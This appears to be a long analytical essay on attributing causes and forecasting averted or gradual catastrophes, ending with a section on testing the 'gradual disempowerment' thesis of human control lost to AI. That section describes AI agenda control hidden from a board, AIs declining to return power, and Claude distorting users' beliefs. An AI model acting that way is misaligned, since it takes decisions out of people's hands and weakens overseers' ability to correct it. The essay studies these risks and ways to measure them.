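Suppose a fish stock collapses only if heavy fishing and unusually cold water coincide. Removing either one reduces the probability of collapse to zero, so the formula attributes 100 per cent of the risk to each. If both were present but either alone would have been enough, removing one makes no difference. The formula then attributes none of the risk to either, although the stock has collapsed and nothing else harmed it. Philosophers call this second case overdetermination.

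Less extreme cases have the same problem. Imagine that a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in a decade. An economic crisis alone would raise this to 6 per cent, packing the courts with loyal judges would raise it to 10, and both together would raise it to 30. The two causes add 28 percentage points, and there are several ways to divide that increase between them.

| Method | Crisis | Court-packing | Interaction | Total |
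|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each cause separately | 20 | 24 | – | 44 |
| Add the crisis first | 4 | 24 | – | 28 |
| Add court-packing first | 20 | 8 | – | 28 |
| Average the two orders | 12 | 16 | – | 28 |
| Count the interaction separately | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |

The attributable fraction corresponds to the first row. It is 20/30, or 67 per cent, for the crisis and 80 per cent for court-packing, so the two add up to more than 100 per cent of the risk. Adding the causes one at a time gives shares that total 100 per cent, but each cause's share depends on the order in which they are added.

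The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. The shares always add up to the total effect, but the method assumes that every order deserves equal weight, which is doubtful if the crisis allowed the government to pack the courts. It also gives fishing and cold water half the blame each, whether both were necessary or either would have been enough. Preventing the next collapse would require removing only one cause in the first case but both in the second.

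Counting the interaction separately avoids an arbitrary split, but whether there is an interaction depends on the scale used to compare risks. The crisis alone triples the risk, and court-packing alone multiplies it by five. Together they multiply it by 15, which is three times five. An analyst who works with ratios would therefore find no interaction, while one who works with percentage points would attribute more than half the added risk to the interaction.

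The shares also depend on how finely people divide the causes. If a collapse needed both a crisis and an attack on the courts, the Shapley value gives each a share of one half. If someone splits the attack into dismissing old judges and appointing new ones, and both steps were necessary, the crisis's share drops to a third although nothing about the collapse has changed.

### 210 explanations for the fall of Rome

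In *Der Fall Roms* (1984), the German historian Alexander Demandt catalogued 210 proposed causes of the fall of the Roman Empire. If all of them had been necessary, each one's share of the blame, as measured by the Shapley value, would be less than half a per cent.

An English version of the catalogue, the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes many opposites, such as centralisation and decentralisation, asceticism and hedonism, militarism and pacifism, and Christianity and polytheism. Opposites can both be right if they refer to different provinces or centuries. But other entries, such as "Bolshevization" and "decline of Nordic character", reflect modern politics more than Roman history.

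It is easy to find causes that fit a long process with a single outcome. Nearly everything about the empire changed over several centuries, so supporters of most theories can cite some trend in the right direction. If each of the 210 factors had drifted up or down at random, about 105 would have moved in the direction their supporters needed.

Historians can exclude some explanations by comparing the two halves of the Roman Empire. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half lasted until 1453. The east was at least as Christian as the west, so Christianity can't have been enough on its own to destroy an empire by the fifth century. It could still have done harm when combined with a problem that only the west had.

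### Judging the past when you know the outcome

Anyone who estimates how likely Rome was to fall already knows that it fell. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgment. Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of those groups received false information.

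Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who thought it had happened gave it 57 per cent. Across four events, believing that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after "sharp reverses" than those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

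An outcome is evidence of how likely it was, so it can be reasonable to revise one's estimate after learning it. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 points higher. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People apparently could not ignore the outcome, even when the task required it.

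Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil. Its planned comparisons found no effect, though an exploratory analysis found a small one of 0.12. The other failure also looked at symptoms of depression and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. The effect probably exists, but its size seems to vary a lot between groups.

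Hindsight bias makes the actual course of events seem more inevitable to a historian than it was. Fischhoff's later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warns that people who find the past unsurprising may underestimate how surprising the future will be. Forecasts written before the collapse are a useful check because nobody can revise them afterwards.

### Building a comparison country

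Comparison cases can help estimate what would otherwise have happened, with less reliance on intuition. Suppose a country's courts scored 60 for independence before a reform, while courts in two other countries scored 80 and 40. An equal mixture of the two matches the first country's score. If the mixture scores 62 ten years later and the country scores 35, the estimated effect of the reform is −27. Economists call the mixture a synthetic control. In practice, a computer weights many countries so that the mixture follows the real country as closely as possible for years before the reform.

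*Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk, 2025) used this method to study Venezuela. In 1999, soon after Hugo Chávez became president, the authorities declared an emergency in the judicial system and set up a commission to evaluate judges. The study covers 1960 to 2021 and draws its mixture from 17 countries, mostly in Latin America. It excludes allies of Chávez such as Bolivia and Ecuador because their governments treated the courts in similar ways.

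V-Dem's experts had already lowered their rating of the independence of Venezuela's highest court from 1.24 in 1993 to 0.45 in 1998. The synthetic control had fallen to a similar level, 0.55. After 1999 the control stayed stable, but Venezuela's score averaged more than 2.6 points below it, a gap over three times the size of Venezuela's earlier fall. Garoupa and colleagues conclude that the decisive damage came at the start of Chávez's presidency, not with the court-packing law of 2004 or under his successor, Nicolás Maduro.

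*Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (Garoupa and Spruk, 2024) similarly traces the collapse of judicial independence in Türkiye to a referendum in 2010 and finds no further significant effect from the better-known one in 2017. Some declines that look gradual may therefore have had an important step that researchers can date.

The Venezuelan date may be unreliable, though. V-Dem's experts rated the courts of 1999 more than a decade later, when they knew what had followed. If hindsight made the first steps look worse than they had seemed at the time, the ratings would show a sharper break than there really was. Garoupa and colleagues find that V-Dem's ratings agree well with other measures of the rule of law across countries, but that doesn't show that their timing is right for Venezuela.

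The gap between Venezuela and its control also includes the effects of everything else that happened only to Venezuela after 1999. The longer the period, the less certain that the first reform caused the gap. *The rise and fall of Argentina*, an earlier study by Spruk (2019), estimates that Argentina would now be about as rich as New Zealand if its political institutions had not repeatedly broken down. The military first overthrew the constitutional order in 1930, so the estimate covers some 80 years of hypothetical history. Spruk also cites research that dates turning points in Argentina's decline relative to Australia and Canada to 1896 and 1899. If that is right, the coup may have deepened the decline but can't have started it.

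To check whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers pretend that the reform happened in each comparison country in turn and calculate the gap there. With 17 comparison countries, the strongest possible result of this simple test is that the real case has the largest gap of the 18, which would happen by chance 1 time in 18, or 5.6 per cent of the time. Garoupa and Spruk accept results of up to 10 or 15 per cent as significant, a lenient standard that is hard to avoid with so few countries. A worldwide catastrophe would leave no unaffected countries to compare.

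### When people heed a warning

A catastrophe that people prevent leaves even less evidence. Suppose an alarmed forecaster gives a disaster a 40 per cent probability if nobody acts and 2 per cent if governments take precautions. A sceptic gives it 2 per cent either way. If governments take precautions, both forecasts give a 98 per cent probability of no disaster. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of a disaster doesn't favour either forecaster, although the sceptic will probably call the warning a false alarm.

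The destruction of the ozone layer is the best example of an averted catastrophe for which scientists can estimate what would have happened if no one had acted. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and they later tightened it into a ban.

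In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of a world in which production of these chemicals had instead kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its 1980 ozone. In a 2015 study, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013. These results are credible because scientists have tested the chemistry in laboratories and the same kind of model reproduces the observed ozone loss.

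The simulations are strong evidence that cutting CFCs prevented a disaster, but weaker evidence of how much of the cut was due to the Montreal Protocol, because they are much less reliable at showing what people would have done without it. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and other countries might have cut production on their own as the damage grew.

The comparison is harder for the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could process 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a faulty program miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

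Critics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less and also had few problems. The many small American firms that had made no repairs didn't report a wave of failures either. Defenders replied that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that everyone benefited when large software companies repaired their products. If so, the countries that did little were not a proper control group, because they had benefited from some of the repairs. The comparison is good evidence that many small organisations could safely have waited and repaired whatever broke, but it doesn't show that banks or telephone companies could have done the same.

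### Wording a forecast that people may act on

A forecaster who expects people to react to a warning should make a separate forecast for each possible response. In 1975, for example, a biologist could have written: "If catches of northern cod average more than 300,000 tons a year until 1985, there is an 80 per cent chance that the stock will then be below 500,000 tons. If they average less than 100,000 tons, the chance is 20 per cent." The forecast should also cover catches in between. Judges would score whichever part applied and cancel the others. The forecaster should define the condition as exactly as the outcome, because a vague condition such as "if governments take serious action" would make it possible to explain away any result.

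The forecaster should also state how likely each response is. If governments have a 70 per cent chance of acting, and the probability of disaster is 5 per cent if they act and 40 per cent if they don't, the overall forecast is 15.5 per cent. Judges can score both the overall forecast and the forecast of the governments' response, whatever governments do.

A forecaster who is sure that governments will act can still exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, because nobody will ever score that part of the forecast. One remedy is to predict things that the precautions won't change. Ozone researchers could predict how fast a given amount of chlorine destroys ozone, and others could check this even after CFC production stopped. Before 2000, engineers could set the clocks of unrepaired computers forward and count the failures. Comparing those counts with a published forecast would have tested the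 warning directly.

Comparing places that acted with places that didn't can mislead as well, because governments tend to act where the danger is greatest. Fisheries with strict quotas might collapse more often than fisheries without them, even if every quota helped. When officials have to phase in a precaution, they could decide by lot which fisheries get it first. For a few years, researchers could then see what happens without it in the fisheries still waiting.

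## Can a gradual loss of human control to AI be forecast or tested?

AI may spread through every country at once, which would leave no unaffected country for comparison. Some researchers fear that as it spreads, people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until they can't recover it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which ends with a shock that brings down a weakened society, gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. Factories, ministries and television stations could keep running efficiently while serving purposes that people no longer choose.

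### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument begins with the claim that institutions today serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary, calls the observation about cultures a great point.

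If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Competition would push firms and governments to adopt it even if nobody wanted the overall result. People would then lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. AI would produce more and more of what they read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. The state could become an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation, according to the summary in Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

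These losses would also reinforce one another. People who earn less can spend less on political campaigns to protect their jobs, and a culture shaped by AI might lead them to think that handing over more decisions is good. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be global and permanent. They think it could plausibly lead to human extinction even if no AI ever rebels, because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources.

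### Which steps can be observed

The easiest step to test is the replacement of workers. If AI mostly replaces people instead of helping them, labour's share of income should fall, especially in the industries that adopt AI fastest. A steady share while AI took over much of the work would count against the hypothesis.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that institutions will serve people less once institutions need them less. Researchers can test this without waiting for better AI, because some governments already need their people less than others do. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Many of these are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so need can't be the only thing that makes a government serve its people. Pensioners are another difficult case.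 Few of them work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, probably because they vote. A defender could reply that pensioners depend on institutions that workers built and still sustain. If so, spending on people who don't work should shrink as workers become less necessary.

If losses of human control reinforce one another, places where AI replaces many workers should lose political influence some years later. The opposite is also possible, since displaced workers might elect a government that taxes AI and shares out the money. The claim that the loss is permanent is the hardest to test, because it means that attempts to regain control would fail, and nobody can observe that until someone tries.

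### Resistance, and who ends up in control

Jedlička objects that in these scenarios each loss of control only leads to further losses, and people hardly fight back. History suggests that they would. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. Fear of advanced AI might even cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", that changes the course of AI development before advanced AI arrives.

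The examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, which fits the theory of Kulveit and colleagues. A strike is useless once the employer can manage without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolution. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will resist while they still have leverage.

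Jedlička criticises the theory but proposes an alternative that is harder to refute. Under this alternative, events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and the outcome of that unrest is not specified. Decades of calm, a successful revolt and a failed one would all be compatible with it.

Other critics find the mechanisms too vague. They ask how shareholders would lose their wealth, and why no politician would win an election by promising to rein in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the story depend either on misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. In the second case, most people would lose influence to other people, not to AI.

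In an online reply, one member of Kulveit's group argued that AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution, not the people nominally in charge of it, and gave the British crown as an example. Officials still collect taxes in His Majesty's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. A critic answered that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and a revolution drove out James II in 1688. If the comparison is right, a loss of control to AI might also have some decisive moments.

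Another co-author could imagine serious disempowerment even if most of the critics' reassuring assumptions held, and expected that the first safeguard to fail would be the rule that AI systems have no legal rights. Observers can at least watch for that change, though the prediction has no date.

### Voting with AI

Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the think tank RAND, wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking a gradual loss of human control to AI. Researchers have planned a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but no version of it seems to be public yet. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes three metrics based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

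In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a board of five people approves building projects by majority vote. Any three members can approve a project, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of humans. AI could weaken the members' position in several ways.

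| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions | Fewest people in any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Five people and two AIs | 35 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Five people and six AIs | 462 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Five people, after an AI has screened the projects | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose influence. The first is human disenfranchisement, which happens here when the board automates two members' work and abolishes their seats. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain votes. If two AIs join the board, two people can win a vote with their support, and if six join, the AIs can approve a project without any human votes. The third is agenda control. An AI that screens the projects never votes, but every approved project needs its consent as well as three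 human votes. The board may never find out which projects the AI rejected.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That description also fits a human dictator, or a board whose five human members must be unanimous, so it matters who is in the coalition. The board with six AIs formally has 462 minimal coalitions. But if the AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide everything, and the board has in effect reached the end state.

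In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Boudreaux gives reasons people might not be able to regain control from AI. The AIs would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many organisations would be costly.

Counting coalitions can mislead because formal rules can be a poor guide to influence. Every British law needs the monarch's assent, so the monarch belongs to every coalition that can pass one, yet no monarch has refused assent since 1708. An official who has to approve every AI decision could similarly have little influence in practice.

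### Overrides and rubber stamps

Boudreaux also suggests watching how people behave, such as how often they override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

A falling override rate can mean that an AI is making fewer mistakes or that officials are missing more of them. Suppose officials check 1,000 of an AI's recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and they override those 100. Two years later they override only 20, so the override rate has fallen from 10 to 2 per cent. If the AI now makes 20 mistakes a month, the officials may still be catching every one. If it still makes 100, they are missing at least 80.

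*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 note on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing whether officials are exercising judgment or rubber-stamping by sending them examples they ought to flag. Officials who catch 90 of 100 planted errors are still exercising judgment, while those who catch 10 are probably rubber-stamping. A commenter on the note points out that such tests mostly cover failures that somebody expected. The tests can also miss problems with incentives, such as when officials notice a mistake but fear being held liable for acting on it.

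The note's main criticism is that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more influence from uses that give them less. In its example, everyone relies on AI to write all their code, but they wouldn't necessarily have lost any important power.

Infobae reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to its securities filing of October 2026. This figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, but not who decides what the software is for or whether anyone could stop a bad change. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and few people think programmers have lost control to them.

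Unlike a compiler, however, an AI model may not do what its users expect. The note therefore counts people as less empowered if they become less able to predict what a system will do. Its example is a remote control for the whole universe, which wouldn't give you much power if you didn't know what the buttons did. To learn whether Anthropic's engineers are losing influence, someone could ask them to predict what a sample of Claude's code does, hide faults in other samples for them to find, and check whether they can still repair an important system without Claude. If the engineers did as well as in earlier years, the 90 per cent figure would be a measure of productivity, but if they did much worse, it would be a reason to worry.

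### 1.5 million conversations

The best data so far on AI's influence over people come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

A filter first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. An AI model then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on three kinds of risk. Claude might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The user might leave moral judgments to Claude. Or the user might hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write to a romantic partner.

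Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

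The ratings are approximate. Over 95 per cent were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass in all but the severe cases.

Anthropic doesn't keep most conversations for long, so the researchers studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But the rise took several months, which suggests the new models weren't the only cause. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain it either.

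The rise may partly reflect who gives feedback and why. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation. Twenty of the conversations are disempowering, and 600 of the ratings are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200, the sample shrinks to 600 conversations, and the same 20 disempowering ones make up 3.3 per cent of it instead of 2 per cent. Sharma and colleagues can't say how much of the increase is real.

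Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs also kept rating their conversations favourably. These ratings suggest that people's own reports, which the LessWrong note lists as one sign of disempowerment, would miss many cases.

The study is about individuals, not institutions. It treats people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate or if their judgments and actions don't reflect their own values. Sharma and colleagues say that the process Kulveit's group describes could happen with or without much individual disempowerment of this kind. A country could lose control of its economy even if every chatbot gave balanced advice, and millions of people could take bad advice about their love lives while parliament and the courts stayed under human control.

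Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people have to compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams are more efficient but their work doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want. There is some evidence that this could happen. In an earlier experiment, writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed. Researchers could track the effect by having the same professionals write some recommendations alone and others with AI, then comparing the positions they take.

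### What the rival view predicts

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They also expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work telling AI what to do and checking the results.

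Both views predict that people will use AI heavily, so figures on use are weak evidence for either. The speed of adoption is slightly stronger evidence. Anthropic's figure of 90 per cent is hard to reconcile with slow change everywhere, but Anthropic builds AI, so it is not a typical company.

The views differ more clearly on whether people can still correct AI systems and take decisions back from them. If AI is a normal technology, reviewers should keep catching serious errors where the stakes are high, and organisations should be able to withdraw a system that works badly. Widespread failure at either would count against that view, as would the replacement of most office workers within a few years.

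The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that human control will weaken as people become less necessary. It would look doubtful if AI replaced a large share of workers while governments kept raising living standards, leaving office when voters rejected them, and reversing unpopular uses of AI. A fall in wages alone wouldn't confirm it, since the money might go to a few human owners.

### Four draft questions

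Each of these questions has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.

1. Will labour's share of income in the American non-farm business sector be at least 5 per cent lower in 2031 than in 2025? Judges should compare the annual averages in the first figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases after 1 June 2032.
2. When a national audit office in an OECD country first publishes a test of officials who review an AI's recommendations, will the officials miss more than half of the planted errors? The test must appear between 2027 and 2030 and include at least 200 errors, each of which two specialists have spotted using the same file. If no such test appears, the question is void.
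3. Take the first ten final court rulings from 2027 onwards that order a public body in an OECD country to stop using an AI system for some class of decisions. In at least eight of these cases, will people be making the decisions one year later, without that system or a similar one? The question is void if there are fewer than ten rulings by the end of 2031.
4. By the end of 2032, will national law in any G20 country allow an AI system to own property in its own name?

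Three judges, named in advance, should rule on doubtful cases, such as what counts as a "similar" system.

The first question is the easiest to resolve, but the result would be the hardest to interpret. Labour's share of American income fell considerably in the 2000s, long before today's AI, so another fall could have other causes. Comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would help show whether AI was the cause. The third question is about ten rulings because a single successful reversal would be likely whichever view is right. The fourth follows from the co-author's expectation about legal rights for AI.

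People on each side should state their probabilities now, as the forecasters who worked on conditional trees did. The percentages below are invented to show how much evidence the answers could provide. Likelihood ratios above 1 favour gradual disempowerment.

| Question | Chance of "yes" under gradual disempowerment | Chance of "yes" if AI is a normal technology | Likelihood ratio for "yes" | Likelihood ratio for "no" |
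|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labour's share falls | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 2. Officials miss most errors | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 3. Courts' orders take effect | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 4. An AI can own property | 15% | 3% | 5.0 | 0.88 |

If the answers were independent, four worrying ones would multiply the odds of gradual disempowerment by 100, while four reassuring ones would divide them by about five. Someone who began at 10 to 1 against would end at 10 to 1 in favour after four worrying answers, or at about 48 to 1 against after four reassuring ones. The real changes should be smaller, because the answers probably aren't independent. For example, a government that relies heavily on AI might both neglect to train its reviewers and struggle to carry out court orders.

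The questions are much less useful if the process won't begin until AI can replace most workers, because believers in gradual disempowerment and their opponents should then give almost the same percentages for these years. Believers would have to say how much work AI must take over before the two forecasts differ, such as half of all paid hours, and set deadlines counted from the year that happens.
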